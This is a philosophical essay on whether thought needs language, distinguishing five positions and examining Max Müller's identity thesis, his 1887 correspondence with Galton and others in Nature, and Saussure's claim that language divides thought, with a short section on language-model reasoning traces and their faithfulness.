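# Whether thought needs language, and what reasoning in words reveals about thinking

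## What it means to say that thought needs language

Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long asked whether people can think without words and, if they can, what words add. Their answers range from the claim that thought and language are the same thing to the claim that language only communicates finished thoughts. Since computer programs began writing out reasoning in ordinary sentences, researchers have asked the same question about machines.

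An example helps to keep the answers apart. Someone moving into a new flat looks at the front door and at the sofa on the pavement, and sees that the sofa will not go through. Briscoe's *Superimposed Mental Imagery* uses nearly this example, in which the mover looks at the door while imagining how the sofa would have to turn to pass it. The mover may have muttered "no chance", or may have said nothing, even silently. But the mover is also an adult who has talked for decades and knows the words "sofa", "door" and "too wide", and it is not obvious whether the judgment depends on that.

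There is some evidence about the moment itself. Briscoe reports studies by Mary Hegarty and co-workers in which people worked out from a still drawing how a set of pulleys would move. Their skill correlated closely with spatial ability but not with verbal ability. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, studied a task closer to the sofa example. They scanned the brains of 40 adults who watched videos of unstable block towers and judged on which half of the floor more blocks would land or, for comparison, whether a tower had more yellow or more blue blocks. They had located each person's language areas beforehand, using sentences and strings of made-up words. During both tower tasks those areas stayed close to their resting level, below their response even to the made-up words,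 though two of the five areas responded slightly more to the falling question than to the colour question. Kean and colleagues limit the finding to this sort of judgement and to the core language areas of the left hemisphere. The scans also cover only brain activity during the tasks. Every participant was a native speaker of English, so the results don't show how someone who had never learned a language would judge the towers.

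### The senses of "thought" and "language"

Thought can mean any mental activity, including perceiving, imagining and feeling, or, more narrowly, combining concepts into judgements and inferences. There is little to dispute in the wide sense, because imagining a sofa being turned counts as thinking and can be done without words. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that some thinking takes place in language, also accepts that some does not. His *Conscious thinking* (1998) gives packing awkward boxes into a car as a clear case of thinking in images.

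The harder question is whether the mover also judged that the sofa will not fit. A judgement can be true or false. It has parts that can turn up in other thoughts, such as this sofa and that door, and it leads to further judgements. For example, if the sofa will not fit but its legs unscrew, it may fit without them. Getting furniture through a gap does not by itself show that any of this took place. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, researchers gave people and ants the same "piano-movers" puzzle of manoeuvring an awkward load. Single ants could not grasp the puzzle as a whole, yet large groups of ants performed better because of the way they moved together. So when someone succeeds at such a task without words, that is only weak evidence that they made a judgement without words.

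Some writers give opposite answers for the two senses. Hanna (2024), in *Is Language Necessary for Human Thinking?*, holds that discursive thinking requires language but thinking without concepts does not. Most of the dispute is about the narrow sense, so "thought" on its own will have that sense from here on.

"Language" can mean either a natural language or a language of thought. A natural language is a public language such as English or a national sign language, so a deaf signer who thinks in signs is thinking in language. Maps and chess notation are also systems of signs, but they aren't natural languages because people can't use them to say whatever they like. Inner speech, which is silent talking to oneself in a natural language, counts as using that language. A language of thought is a supposed inner system of symbols with its own grammar, distinct from any natural language. The philosopher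 Jerry Fodor proposed one, called "mentalese". According to Times Higher Education's *Constructing the grammar of inner speech*, public language on this view merely expresses thoughts that already exist. If one person says that all thought needs language, meaning mentalese, and another says that thought needs no language, meaning English, they aren't contradicting each other.

### Five claims

The strongest claim is the identity thesis, which the philologist Max Müller defended in lectures at the Royal Institution in London in 1887, printed as *Three Introductory Lectures on the Science of Thought*. It holds that thought and language are two sides of one thing, so neither can exist without the other. On this view, if the mover judged that the sofa would not fit, words were present, however faint or quick, and if no words were present, the mover saw and imagined but did not think.

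Constitutive dependence is the slightly weaker claim that each act of thinking consists at least partly in using language. The rest may consist of images, and words may also run through someone's head idly, without any thinking. A sentence can accompany a thought, or even help it along, without being part of it. Carruthers offers a test. Suppose someone says inwardly "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel" and then decides to walk to work. The sentence is part of the thought if it leads to the decision directly. If the mind first has to turn the sentence into a wordless state with the same content, and that state leads to the decision, then the sentence only gave access to the thought. O'Brien and Opie, in *Internalizing communication*, make a similar distinction when they suggest that words are a tool people think with rather than a medium they think in.

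Some people claim constitutive dependence for every thought, others only for some kinds. If it holds for every thought, the mover's judgement was partly verbal, and the imagined turning of the sofa was only material for that judgement. Carruthers claims it only for certain kinds, including conscious thoughts that one could report as "I thought that such and such", so his claim need not cover the imagined turning. The claims also differ in how strong the "needs" is. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), Carruthers separates philosophers such as Donald Davidson, who take it to be a conceptual truth that thought requires language, from those who make a factual claim about how human minds happen to work. The factual claim allows that other minds, animal or artificial, could do the same kind of thinking without language.

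Developmental dependence means that a thinker must have learned a language to acquire some ability, but need not use language each time they exercise it. Carruthers's examples are the concepts of the electron, the neutrino and DNA, which nobody deprived of language would acquire. Exact number is a more everyday example. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live among people who count. A mover who measures the sofa at 95 centimetres and the doorway at 80 is therefore using an ability learned through language, whether or not they compare the two in words. It is much less clear that a mover who judges the fit by eye depends on having learned a language.

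The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that thought has no distinct ideas until language divides it, a claim that can be called the structuring thesis. On this view, without language the mover in front of the door would have some mental life, but no distinct idea of a sofa, a door or fitting. An adult speaker has those ideas, but the thesis leaves open whether the words must be active each time the speaker uses the ideas.

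The last view is the expressive one, that people form thoughts without natural language and then use it to communicate them. Carruthers calls this the communicative conception and describes it as the usual one among cognitive scientists. On this view, the mover had the whole judgement before saying "it won't fit", and would have had it without the words. If the mover said the words silently, they were reporting the judgement to themselves.

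The claims differ in how much they cover, and so in what could show them to be false.

| Claim | Which thoughts | When thinking needs language | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity thesis | Every thought | At every moment | One thought without language, or real language without thought |
| Constitutive dependence | Every thought, or certain kinds | At every moment | A thought of that kind in someone who is using no language at the time |
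| Developmental dependence | Usually certain kinds | While learning the ability | The ability in someone who never learned a language |
| Structuring thesis | Every distinct idea | Before there can be distinct ideas | Distinct ideas in an infant or animal without language |
| Expressive view | Every thought | Never, except to communicate | A kind of thought that people lose whenever language, and nothing else, fails them |

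If the identity thesis is true, every thought depends constitutively on language. The converse does not hold, because a thought could be part words and part picture. Constitutive dependence implies that the thinker has learned a language, because nobody can use a language they do not have. Developmental dependence implies this too, but it also holds that the ability works without language once someone has it, which constitutive dependence rules out. The structuring thesis implies that all thought in the narrow sense requires having learned a language. It implies constitutive dependence only with the added assumption that the divisions last no longer than the words do.

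The expressive view rules out the identity thesis and constitutive dependence, even when these are limited to a single kind of thought. It is compatible with developmental dependence for thoughts about electrons and neutrinos because, as Carruthers points out, language can supply a mind with concepts and beliefs without taking part in the thinking that uses them. But it conflicts with the structuring thesis over a child's first words. If those words communicate a thought the child has already formed, then the child had distinct ideas before having a language.

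These relations explain why people often apply good evidence to the wrong claim. An adult who has lost language through a stroke and still reasons well is a counterexample to constitutive dependence for that sort of reasoning, but not to developmental dependence, because the adult learned to speak long before the stroke. Children who acquire language late often develop other abilities late too. This fits developmental dependence, but Carruthers is right that it doesn't show that the children's thinking involves language. The expressive view is also compatible with people reasoning worse when they cannot talk to themselves. On an account that Carruthers takes from the philosopher Andy Clark, an inner sentence can work like a note on paper, keeping a result available while the thinker goes on to the next step. A long calculation might be impossible without such notes, even though each thought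 in it is wordless. To refute the expressive view, an experimenter would have to show that the words did more than help memory, which is hard to do.

### Words as evidence of thought

The dispute now includes language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. Given a passage such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the values to reduce the error between the prediction and the text that actually follows. To write, the model adds a token to the text and predicts again from the longer text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and to reason. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, text in the form of steps towards the answer,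 before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, markers set off the trace as a block of "thinking". According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), the program that scores the model's answers during training receives only the final response, not that block. The user may not see the trace either. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares such traces to the inner monologues that people report, and Lupyan et al. also liken them to inner speech.

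One question about words as evidence of thought is whether there is any thought behind them, whoever or whatever produces them. A visitor who has learned only one English phrase, "it won't fit", can say it on cue without judging whether a sofa will fit. When Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, says that language models reason, he means only that they produce reasonable inferences over a wide range of subjects. He sets aside whether they have the mental states that go with inference in people, which is what a sceptic would want to know.

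The other question is whether the words show what the thought was. The mover did think, but may give the wrong reason, saying that the arms of the sofa stick out too far when the imagined sofa actually got stuck on the radiator in the hall. For a language model, the matching question is whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it states the factors and steps that produced the answer. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers want to use written reasoning to interpret models and keep them safe, and that this assumes the reasoning is faithful.

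The difficulty of the two questions depends on which of the five claims is true. If the identity thesis is true, real language guarantees thought, and the question about machines becomes whether their output is real language. If the expressive view is true, words are reports of thought, and a report can be mistaken or describe thinking that never happened. If constitutive dependence is true, the words someone thinks in are part of the thinking, but the words they give afterwards may be different.

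## Müller's argument that thought and language are one

Max Müller, who defended the identity thesis, was a German-born Sanskrit scholar at Oxford. He believed that the history of words could settle questions philosophers had left open. His 1887 lectures introduced a much longer book, *The Science of Thought*. The lectures are loosely organized, but they contain an argument with four steps. First, thinking is adding and subtracting. Second, thinkers add and subtract concepts. Third, nobody can hold on to a concept without a name for it. Fourth, nobody can therefore think without signs, and words are the chief signs.

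### From adding and subtracting to names

Müller followed the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes in treating thinking as addition and subtraction. On this account, every statement either affirms or denies something. To say that A is B is to add A to the things counted under B, and to say that A is not B is to take it away from them. Someone who thinks that a sofa is too wide adds it to the things that are too wide. Müller supported this with etymology, noting for example that the Latin *cogito*, "I think", comes from a verb meaning to shake together, but this shows at most how Latin speakers once pictured thinking. The account is also rather crude, since it is hard to see what someone adds or subtracts in thinking that the sofa would fit if its legs came off. But Müller was open about defining thought only in the narrow sense. Descartes had used "thinking" in the wide sense, and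 Müller agreed that people can sense, enjoy and fear things without words.

The claim about concepts owes a lot to Kant. On this view, the mind takes a sensation of light or darkness to have a cause and places that cause in space and time, but does not know what the cause is until it can bring it under a general concept. Müller imagines people who dig up gold for the first time. The glitter might startle them, as it might an animal, but they begin to know something about the lump when they class it with other glittering things. They learn more when they find that it bends without breaking, because they can then bring it under another concept.

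The argument then depends on whether a heading needs a name. Müller holds that it does, partly on the basis of examples. A teacher can show a pupil a wheel, or tie the pupil to a pole with a rope and have them run round it, but he thinks the pupil gets the concept of a perfect circle only with a name and a definition. He also claims that people whose language has no word for "father-in-law" know their wife's father but lack the concept of a father-in-law. This second example is weak, because "my wife's father" expresses the same relation, and these people can evidently think of it. Müller would reply that they are using the names "wife" and "father". They are, but this means that a concept doesn't need a name of its own.

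Müller makes a better argument in his Gifford lecture on language and thought, which he gave soon afterwards. He borrows it from the philosopher George Berkeley. Nobody can form a general picture of a triangle, because the picture would have to be right-angled, obtuse and acute at once. Müller makes the same point about dogs. Francis Galton had photographed human faces on top of one another, and Müller suggests doing this with a greyhound, a spaniel, a St Bernard and a terrier. He predicts that the result would be a monster. Yet people do think about dogs in general, so something other than a picture must make the thought general. He says the mind needs a word as a handle to single out the white that snow, milk, chalk and linen share.

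Müller's point about pictures is convincing, but it does not follow that the handle has to be a word. He does not rule out that a creature could instead have a settled ability to treat white things alike and draw conclusions from their being white, or that it could have a language of thought.

Müller used "words" broadly, to include figures, hieroglyphs, Chinese characters and three raised fingers, and said he maintained only that thought cannot exist without signs. This makes thought depend on language, but identity also requires the converse, that language cannot exist without thought. Müller based the converse on what he meant by a name, arguing that a sound without a meaning is no more a name than an empty shell is an egg or a corpse is a man. He therefore compared thought and language to the two sides of a coin, which people can tell apart but not separate, and to the convex and concave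 surfaces of a lens. But the two sides of a coin are still distinct, and one can wear smooth while the other stays sharp. Müller opened his third lecture by calling thought and language identical, "or at all events, inseparable", though his argument could establish at most that they are inseparable.

### Ghosts and predecessors

Müller held that there is no wordless thought, and that many people believe in it because they have two nouns, "thought" and "language", and suppose that there must be two things to match. He called this philosophical mythology and gave other examples. People who are hungry say that they "have" hunger, and then psychologists ask where in us it is. People who reason say that they "have" reason, and the crowds of revolutionary Paris made a goddess of it. In the same way, people come to imagine that thought can exist apart from language as a "disembodied ghost". He was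 sure that this belief would one day seem as strange as the belief in witches.

He may well be right that thinking is something people do and not a thing inside them, but that does not settle whether they can do it without words. Walking and talking are also things people do, and people can walk without talking. His diagnosis explains the belief in wordless thought only if the earlier steps have already shown that belief to be false. Müller also applies his warning inconsistently. He treats the Greeks' use of one word, *logos*, for both speech and reason as a mark of insight, even though by his own reasoning the number of nouns does not prove how many things there are.

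Müller denied that his thesis was new. According to *Friedrich Max Müller* (1993), a Dutch survey of his life and work, he combined the ideas of Johann Gottfried Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt with the comparative study of Indo-European languages. Plato had expressed a similar idea much earlier, describing thinking in the *Theaetetus* and the *Sophist* as a silent conversation of the soul with itself. Müller's list of predecessors in his 1887 lectures begins only with the medieval philosopher Abelard, and it includes Kant's remark that to think is to speak with oneself. In earlier lectures, Müller had said, "To think is to speak low, to speak is to think loud," in a passage that his friend, the philosopher Ludwig Noiré, reproduces in *My Own Theory on the Origin of Language*.

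The people on Müller's list did not all hold the same view. Humboldt said that intellect and language are not separate in reality, and the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher said that every thought is already a word. Both statements express the identity thesis, or something close to it. Herder said that human beings could never have acquired reason without language, which is a claim about developmental dependence. Johann Georg Hamann called language the foundation of the whole faculty of thinking, but also the point from which reason misunderstands itself. John Locke said only that most people, if not all, use words in their private reasoning, at least about complex matters.

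Müller rejected Locke's qualifier "most", as well as the claim by logicians of his own day that people "hardly ever" think without words. He said a mathematician would look foolish claiming to need numbers for higher mathematics but not for simple sums. The comparison is less damaging to these qualified views than he thought, because a host can see that there is a chair for every guest without counting chairs or guests, and may need numerals only when the party gets large.

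### Eight hundred roots

Müller thought that words themselves gave him evidence the philosophers lacked. A root is the part of a word that carries its main meaning, as "give" does in "giver". Ancient Indian grammarians had listed about 2,000 roots for Sanskrit. Müller kept the 800 or so that appear in the literature and grouped them by meaning. Seventeen of them, for example, mean to plait, sew, bind or unite, and about thirty mean to crush, rub or smooth. He ended with 121 concepts and claimed that every thought anyone has had derives from them, directly or indirectly. His main example is a root meaning to tether. He claimed that the Latin words for cattle, money and peace come from it, as do, through Latin, the English words "peculiar", "pay" and "pagan".

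The roots matter to Müller's argument because they stand for kinds of action, such as digging, striking and rubbing. They do not name particular things or imitate noises. So in the oldest layer of language he could reach, he found general ideas and words together.

But the count of 121 depends on how broadly one groups the meanings, and Müller himself said he could easily have got below it. It also covers only one language. Besides, the history of a word is a poor guide to what its users could think. By his account "queer" comes from a German word for "across", yet someone who finds a noise queer is not thinking of anything lying crosswise. The speakers who first used the old word for oddity presumably had some idea of what they wanted it to mean, in which case the idea came before its name.

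Müller also had to explain where the roots came from. He rejected the theories that words began as imitations of animals or as cries of feeling, which he had nicknamed the bow-wow and pooh-pooh theories, because neither a bark nor a groan expresses a general idea. Instead he adopted Noiré's theory that roots began as the calls people make when they row, dig or spin together. Everyone in the group knows the call, and repetition gives it a fixed form. Since they make it whenever they dig, it goes with digging in general rather than with one stroke of the spade. Noiré put more weight on the result of the work, such as the hole, which all the workers can see and refer to. He argued that even words for eating go back to dividing up food, because sharing a meal is a group activity and hunger is not.

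In the preface to the lectures, Müller describes how a cry becomes a word. People are conscious of their own repeated acts and notice that a cry accompanies them. They then use the cry to recall the act, and finally add other elements to it, so that "dig-here" can mean a hole. The first concept, he says, is the consciousness of many acts as one. In this sequence, though, that consciousness comes before the sign, which conflicts with his view that concepts need signs.

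Müller seems to have felt the difficulty. In the Gifford lecture he accepts that a sign for many things already required something conceptual, yet he also says that concept and sign arise together and that, strictly speaking, the sign comes first. He tries to resolve this by saying that the cry accompanies the consciousness of the act from the beginning. But rowers also sweat every time they row, and nobody thinks that sweating lets them conceive of rowing. Müller needed to explain why the cry does more than accompany the thought, and he does not.

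### The letters to *Nature*

Galton, who had collected people's accounts of their mental imagery, wrote to the journal *Nature* in May 1887. He took Müller's thesis to mean that there was a gulf between humans and speechless animals that evolution by small steps could never cross. On that reading, a single person who thought without words would disprove Müller's theory, and Galton offered himself as an example.

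When a mechanical part did not fit, Galton examined it, chose the right tools and repaired it, often without thinking of a single word. At billiards he traced the ball's probable course from cushion to cushion by eye before he played. He worked out his chess moves by eye too, though only one or two ahead. When fencing, he had no time for words. He also described how he would add up the strokes of a clock over twelve hours, by writing the numbers from 1 to 12 in a row and from 12 to 1 below it. Each column adds up to 13, and the twelve columns count every stroke twice, so the answer is half of 13 × 12, or 78. Galton did not claim that everyone was like him. He thought that a fairly small number of people habitually think without words, and that Müller had wrongly assumed all minds were like his own very literary one.

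Müller replied that Galton had the words but did not pronounce them. Galton had said that he could stop mental words from presenting themselves, and Müller asked what that could mean unless the words were there. He argued that "tool", "defect" and "fit" were all present, just as people can pay a cabman half a crown without pronouncing "two shillings and sixpence". He wrote that billiards and fencing were quick action, like a snake's strike, rather than thinking, but he counted chess as thinking because a player has to handle the king, queen and knights according to what their names mean.

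Galton answered that the words he suppressed were not part of his reasoning. While considering whether pulling down a tobacconist's shop would make room for a new street, he pictured the row of houses without it. The picture brought to mind the smell of the shop, which he suppressed because it was irrelevant. Words came to him by association in the same way, and he suppressed them for the same reason. The comparison is fair, since the smell coming to mind does not show that he used it to reason.

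Pearson objects in *Life of Francis Galton* that a chess player may connect a move with the shape of the piece rather than its name. He adds that Müller obscures the matter by saying "name and concept" together. That criticism is fair, because the dispute was about whether the concept needs the name. Müller's position is stronger on the clock example. Galton wrote figures, which Müller had always counted as signs, so a silent sum on paper is not a counterexample.

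The larger problem is that Müller's two replies together cover any case Galton could have described, so none could count against the thesis. Müller said that Galton's activity contained unspoken words when it looked like reasoning, and that it was not reasoning when it left no room for words. Galton's evidence also has a weakness, because it rests on his own report of what went on in his mind, and psychologists only later found more careful ways of collecting such reports.

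### Inventing dominoes and playing dominoes

George Romanes, a naturalist who wrote on animal minds, pointed out in June that Müller was defending two different views. The first is that words must pass through the mind, at least silently, whenever a person thinks. The second is that people need words to form concepts, but the concepts no longer depend on words once formed, as a building stands after its scaffolding is removed.

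Romanes took his example, dominoes, from Müller, who had told Galton that one might teach deaf people the game but that, left to themselves, they would not invent it. Romanes agreed that nobody could have invented dominoes without simple concepts of number, and he took it as settled that concepts need names. But he argued that a player who lays a five against a five does not have to state that the numbers match. He cited a performing dog whose skill at dominoes a Dr Carpenter had investigated and believed genuine. He also mentioned people with aphasia, who lose their words but may keep their reason.

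Romanes's distinction is between constitutive and developmental dependence, and in his answer Müller mostly took the developmental side. He found it strange that anyone suspected him of believing that people silently rehearse words whenever they think. The word "therefore" can stand for pages of argument that nobody recites. Moving a castle in chess may become a habit, though after a wrong move the opponent will appeal to what "castle" originally meant. In the Gifford lecture he compares words to the leading-strings that hold up a small child, which a strong man would hardly believe he had once needed. In the 1887 lectures, however, he had said that people can no more think without words than breathe without lungs. That comparison implies that adults still need words to think, which is inconsistent with the comparison to leading-strings.

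Müller also defended the stronger claim by comparing silent reasoners to mathematicians who work with logarithms. The mathematicians are still dealing with numbers, though indirectly, and he thought that silent reasoners deal with "half-vanished words" in the same way. The comparison is weak because anyone can see the mathematician's signs on the page, while the dispute is about whether the silent reasoner has any signs at all.

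### How language could have begun

Another correspondent, Arthur Ebbels, granted that thought and language are inseparable on Müller's definitions, but denied that this made all wordless thought impossible. He argued that if people could not think without language or have language without thinking, they could never have acquired either, except by a miracle. Ebbels found it easier to believe that people gradually found signs for their shadowy thoughts, and that thoughts and signs then improved each other.

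Müller answered that Ebbels could not have read his book, whose object was to explain the beginning of language without miracles. The book traced language to Noiré's work cries. This meets the objection only if the diggers' consciousness of digging is not yet thought until the cry has become its sign. Müller had told Galton something similar, that embryonic thought is only the material out of which thought may spring. If so, he and Ebbels largely agree about the history, since both begin with something vague and wordless that signs then make definite. They disagree about whether to call that wordless beginning thought, which Ebbels had said was a question of definition and not of fact.

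The American Sanskrit scholar William Dwight Whitney had been attacking Müller's account of language for much longer. The bibliography of *F. Max Müller and the Development of Linguistic Science* lists reviews by him from 1865 onwards and a book of criticism from 1892. Whitney regarded a language as an institution that a community makes and hands down so that its members can communicate. He thought that people have an idea first and then find a name for it, and that only convention connects the two. This is a version of the expressive view. It also counts against Müller's claim that thought and language are identical, because Müller himself granted that *canis*, *chien* or *Hund* would do as well as "dog", and a thought that can go with any of four words is not identical to any of them.

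In the Gifford lecture, Müller replies to people who think as Whitney did, without naming him. He says there is no store of empty sounds from which people could fetch a name for an idea they already have. He also says that no one meets a concept without a name, any more than a rabbit without a skin. In his example, someone who has never heard of elephants will still call one an animal or, failing that, a thing.

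Noiré's theory undermines the point about empty sounds, because his rowers and diggers had their calls before the calls meant anything. The elephant is a better example, but it does not prove Müller's claim. If the same person sees a second elephant and recognises it as another of those, they have put two animals under a heading for which they have no name, since "animal" is far too wide. Müller could insist that they have only an image until they can name some distinguishing feature, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

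### Deaf people and animals

People who attended the lectures asked about deaf people who do not speak. Müller first replied that a few anomalies should not influence a general argument, but that does not defend a claim about all thought. His better answer was that visible signs, like sounds, can embody thought. One letter to *Nature* described the mutes of the sultan's palace in Constantinople, who took a keen interest in politics and conversed in signs that were not based on words. Müller was right to welcome the example, because conversation in signs fits his claim.

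For the harder case of a deaf person with no shared language, Müller relied on the biologist T. H. Huxley, who held that a man born mute and confined to mute companions would show few higher signs of intellect than an orang-utan or a chimpanzee. Müller gave no observations to support this, and in *Nature* he retreated, saying he would not venture to deny that such people might act rationally.

Müller was more candid about how much depended on the definition of thinking when he discussed animals. He saw no grounds for denying that they think if thinking includes perceiving, remembering and fearing, but he could not allow that they think "if we define thinking by speaking". A correspondent, Arthur Nicols, described putting animals in unfamiliar situations with two or three ways of escape. They tried them all and settled on the one Nicols would have chosen. Müller did not dispute this. He answered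 that an animal may say "Oh!" but cannot say "I am surprised". This separates a cry from a judgement in words, but it has little bearing on Nicols's animals, which chose a way out without needing words.

Müller takes up the other half of the thesis, that there is no language without thought, when he discusses parrots in *Three Lectures on the Science of Language*. In his view, a parrot that says "poor Polly" has not learned to speak. It imitates sounds to get sugar or avoid punishment, and no parrots have ever made a language and taught it to their young. So he would not accept well-formed words as language unless they expressed concepts.

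### What the definition settles

Müller's stated definition of thinking as adding and subtracting concepts does not mention language, so it does not make his thesis true by stipulation. Galton could have accepted it and still claimed to think without words. In the arguments over billiards and animals, however, Müller fell back on a narrower definition, on which nothing counts as thinking unless it is at least indirectly speaking. This makes the identity thesis true but uninformative about someone who looks at a sofa and a door in silence. That person may still be making a judgement, even if we don't call it thinking.

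The remaining claim, that people acquire general concepts only by having signs for them, could turn out to be false. It asserts developmental dependence on a very wide scale, and is most plausible for exact and abstract concepts such as 78, a perfect circle or the powers of a knight in chess. It is much less so for white things, dogs and elephants, which a creature might learn to sort and recognise by looking. Müller's evidence could not decide between these cases, because nearly all of it came from words, and so from people who already had a language.

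## Saussure's argument that language divides thought into ideas

Ferdinand de Saussure, a Swiss specialist in the early Indo-European languages, agreed with Whitney that only convention ties a word to its meaning, but disagreed that the idea comes before the name. He held that without signs there are no separate ideas to name.

Saussure's argument appears in the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which two colleagues produced after his death in 1913. He had taught general linguistics at Geneva three times between 1907 and 1911. Joseph (2022) explains in *Saussure's dichotomies and the shapes of structuralist semiotics* that Albert Sechehaye put together Saussure's own notes and those of his students, and Charles Bally drafted the book from them.

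### Signs and values

Saussure objected to the common view of a language as a list of names for things, because it assumes that ideas exist before words. In his account, a linguistic sign has two sides, both mental. The signifier is the sound pattern of a word as speakers have it in mind, which is how they can recite verse to themselves without moving their lips. The signified is the concept that goes with it. The link between the two is arbitrary, in that nothing about the concept requires that particular sound. An ox is *boeuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. Individual speakers cannot choose these links, though, because they inherit them from earlier generations.

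A sign also has a value, which depends on the other signs in the same language. Saussure compares words to coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one has to know how much bread it buys and how it compares with a one-franc piece. Similarly, a word stands for an idea, and neighbouring words limit what it covers. French has *redouter*, *craindre* and *avoir peur* for dreading, fearing and being afraid. If *redouter* disappeared, its content would pass to the other two, changing their values.

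His best-known example is *mouton*, which French speakers use for both the animal and its meat, whereas English speakers call the animal a sheep and the meat mutton. A French speaker and an English speaker can point at the same animal and mean the same thing by *mouton* and "sheep", but the two words differ in value because only English has a separate word for the meat. Grammatical forms can differ in value too. The Sanskrit plural covers less than the French plural because Sanskrit has a separate form for two of something, such as eyes or arms.

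Saussure applied this reasoning to sounds as well. French speakers usually pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth, but many can use the tip of the tongue without causing confusion because no French word depends on the difference. German speakers cannot replace *r* with the *ch* of *Bach*, since German uses both. He concluded that a language contains only differences, and that a concept is most exactly described as what the others are not.

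Joseph traces this way of thinking to a book that Saussure wrote at twenty, on the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the reconstructed ancestor of Latin, Greek and Sanskrit. Saussure ignored how the vowels had sounded and asked how each one functioned in the system. This is a sensible way to study sounds that nobody can hear any more, but it is less obviously right for concepts. The concept of a sheep seems to involve wool and four legs, as well as a contrast with other concepts such as that of a goat.

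### A shapeless mass

Saussure opens his chapter on linguistic value with the psychological claim that thought, apart from its expression in words, is a "shapeless and indistinct mass", and that "nothing is distinct before the appearance of language". Sound has no natural units either. Language divides thought and sound together, so that a piece of each becomes distinct at the same time.

Saussure compares the meeting of thought and sound to air lying on a sheet of water. When the air pressure changes, the surface breaks up into waves. The waves form where air and water meet and did not exist in either beforehand, just as signs form where thought meets sound. He also compares language to a sheet of paper with thought on the front and sound on the back, where nobody can cut one side without cutting the other. The paper also illustrates value, because a cut piece's relation to the pieces next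 to it differs from the relation between its own front and back.

Saussure's images of water and paper don't quite agree. The waves that air makes in water depend partly on the water, and a thicker liquid would ripple differently. A blank sheet of paper, however, gives no reason to cut in one place rather than another. Saussure needs the paper image because he says that values are entirely relative and that nothing outside the language fixes them.

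Saussure's sheet of paper resembles Müller's coin, but the two men disagree about what exists without language. Müller held that there is no thought without words. Saussure held that something mental comes before language, and he was willing to call it thought, but it has no distinct parts, like an uncut sheet. So on Müller's view a person without any language does not think, while on Saussure's the person has thought but cannot clearly and consistently tell one idea from another. Müller did grant Galton that there is an "embryonic" material out of which thought may spring, which brings their views on this point closer together. They differ more over how ideas arise. Müller tied each concept to its own name, so a group of diggers with a single call could have a single concept. For Saussure a single sign would have no value, because no other sign would limit it, so ideas have to arrive as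 a system.

### From words that differ to ideas that do not exist

Saussure's main argument for the shapeless mass comes from comparing languages. It has four steps, the last of which he leaves partly unspoken:

1. If words stood for ideas that existed before language, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language.
2. Many words have no exact equivalent.
3. So words do not stand for ideas that existed before language.
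4. So there were no distinct ideas before language.

Saussure supports the second step with several examples. French *louer* means both to pay rent for a house and to receive rent for it, while German uses *mieten* for the first and *vermieten* for the second. He says Hebrew verbs do not distinguish past, present and future. Slavic verbs regularly mark whether an action is complete or still going on. French speakers find this distinction difficult, and Saussure thinks they would not if the categories had been in their minds from the start.

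Other people wrote the *Course*, but a student's notes of Saussure's lecture of 4 July 1911, printed in his *Third Course of Lectures on General Linguistics* (1993), contain the same inference with a different example. French *cher*, "dear", corresponds to two German words, *lieb* and *teuer*, and Saussure concludes that there was no notion of *cher* before the language. He makes the same claim more cautiously in the notes than in the *Course*. He says that ideas apart from language "probably do not exist", or exist only in a form one might call amorphous. He adds that people could "probably" not distinguish two ideas clearly without language, and he counts internal language as language. Neither "probably" appears in the corresponding passage of the *Course*. But he also says in the notes that nothing at all is distinct in thought before the sign, and that this is the main thing.

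Saussure's other manuscripts do not remove this argument either. According to *Saussure's Notes of 1881–1885 on Inner Speech, Linguistic Signs and Language Change*, he was already teaching much of his account of language a quarter of a century before the Geneva lectures. Paskaleva (2024), in *Pre-structuralist semiology*, considers the *Course* a rather distorted version of his ideas and draws on papers from the early 1890s, found in a family mansion in 1996. But on her reading, those papers also describe meaning as a relation among elements that do not exist in advance. A third article, *Rileggendo il terzo corso di linguistica generale di Ferdinand de Saussure (1910–1911)*, finds that the editors rearranged the last course and hid the limits Saussure set on arbitrariness. The limits it lists come from the systematic character of language, changes in pronunciation and time, not from any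 shape that thought has of its own.

### Where the inference fails

The first step assumes that people everywhere start with the same ideas and that every language gives each idea exactly one word. Neither has to be true. French speakers might have separate ideas of a sheep and its meat, and simply use one word, *mouton*, for both. Someone who orders *mouton* in a restaurant expects meat. A tenant who uses the verb *louer*, which can mean either "to rent" or "to rent out", knows who will be paying. Saussure himself, lecturing in French, could explain both meanings.

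Saussure could reply, perhaps correctly, that French speakers draw these distinctions with other words, such as those for meat, paying and receiving. But then the distinctions a person can make do not depend on how the language divides meaning between any particular pair of words, and the mismatch between *mouton* and "sheep" is no longer evidence about what anyone can think. His example of the French *r* raises the same problem. French does not use the difference between the two pronunciations to distinguish words, but a French listener can hear it. If speakers can notice a difference in sound that their language does not mark, they can presumably also notice a difference between ideas that it does not mark.

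The move from the third step to the fourth is equally weak. If people without language had a few distinct ideas, perhaps of animals, food and danger, and each language combined and extended them in its own way, word meanings would still vary between languages as Saussure describes, and few words would exactly match an original idea. His examples fit this account as well as they fit his claim that thought without language is a shapeless mass.

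The word "idea" is also ambiguous here. The English translator of the *Course* notes that between May and July 1911, a period that includes the July lecture, Saussure used his old terms, "idea" and "sign", interchangeably with his new ones, "signified" and "signifier". If an idea is a signified, the claim that no ideas exist before language is true almost by definition, because a signified is one half of a linguistic sign. The claim then gives no information about the mind of someone who has no signs. Saussure evidently meant more than this, since he introduced the claim as a psychological one. But Joseph reports that Saussure thought himself unqualified to pronounce on how signs work in the mind, and the only direct support he gives for the claim is that philosophers and linguists have always agreed on it, although Whitney had not.

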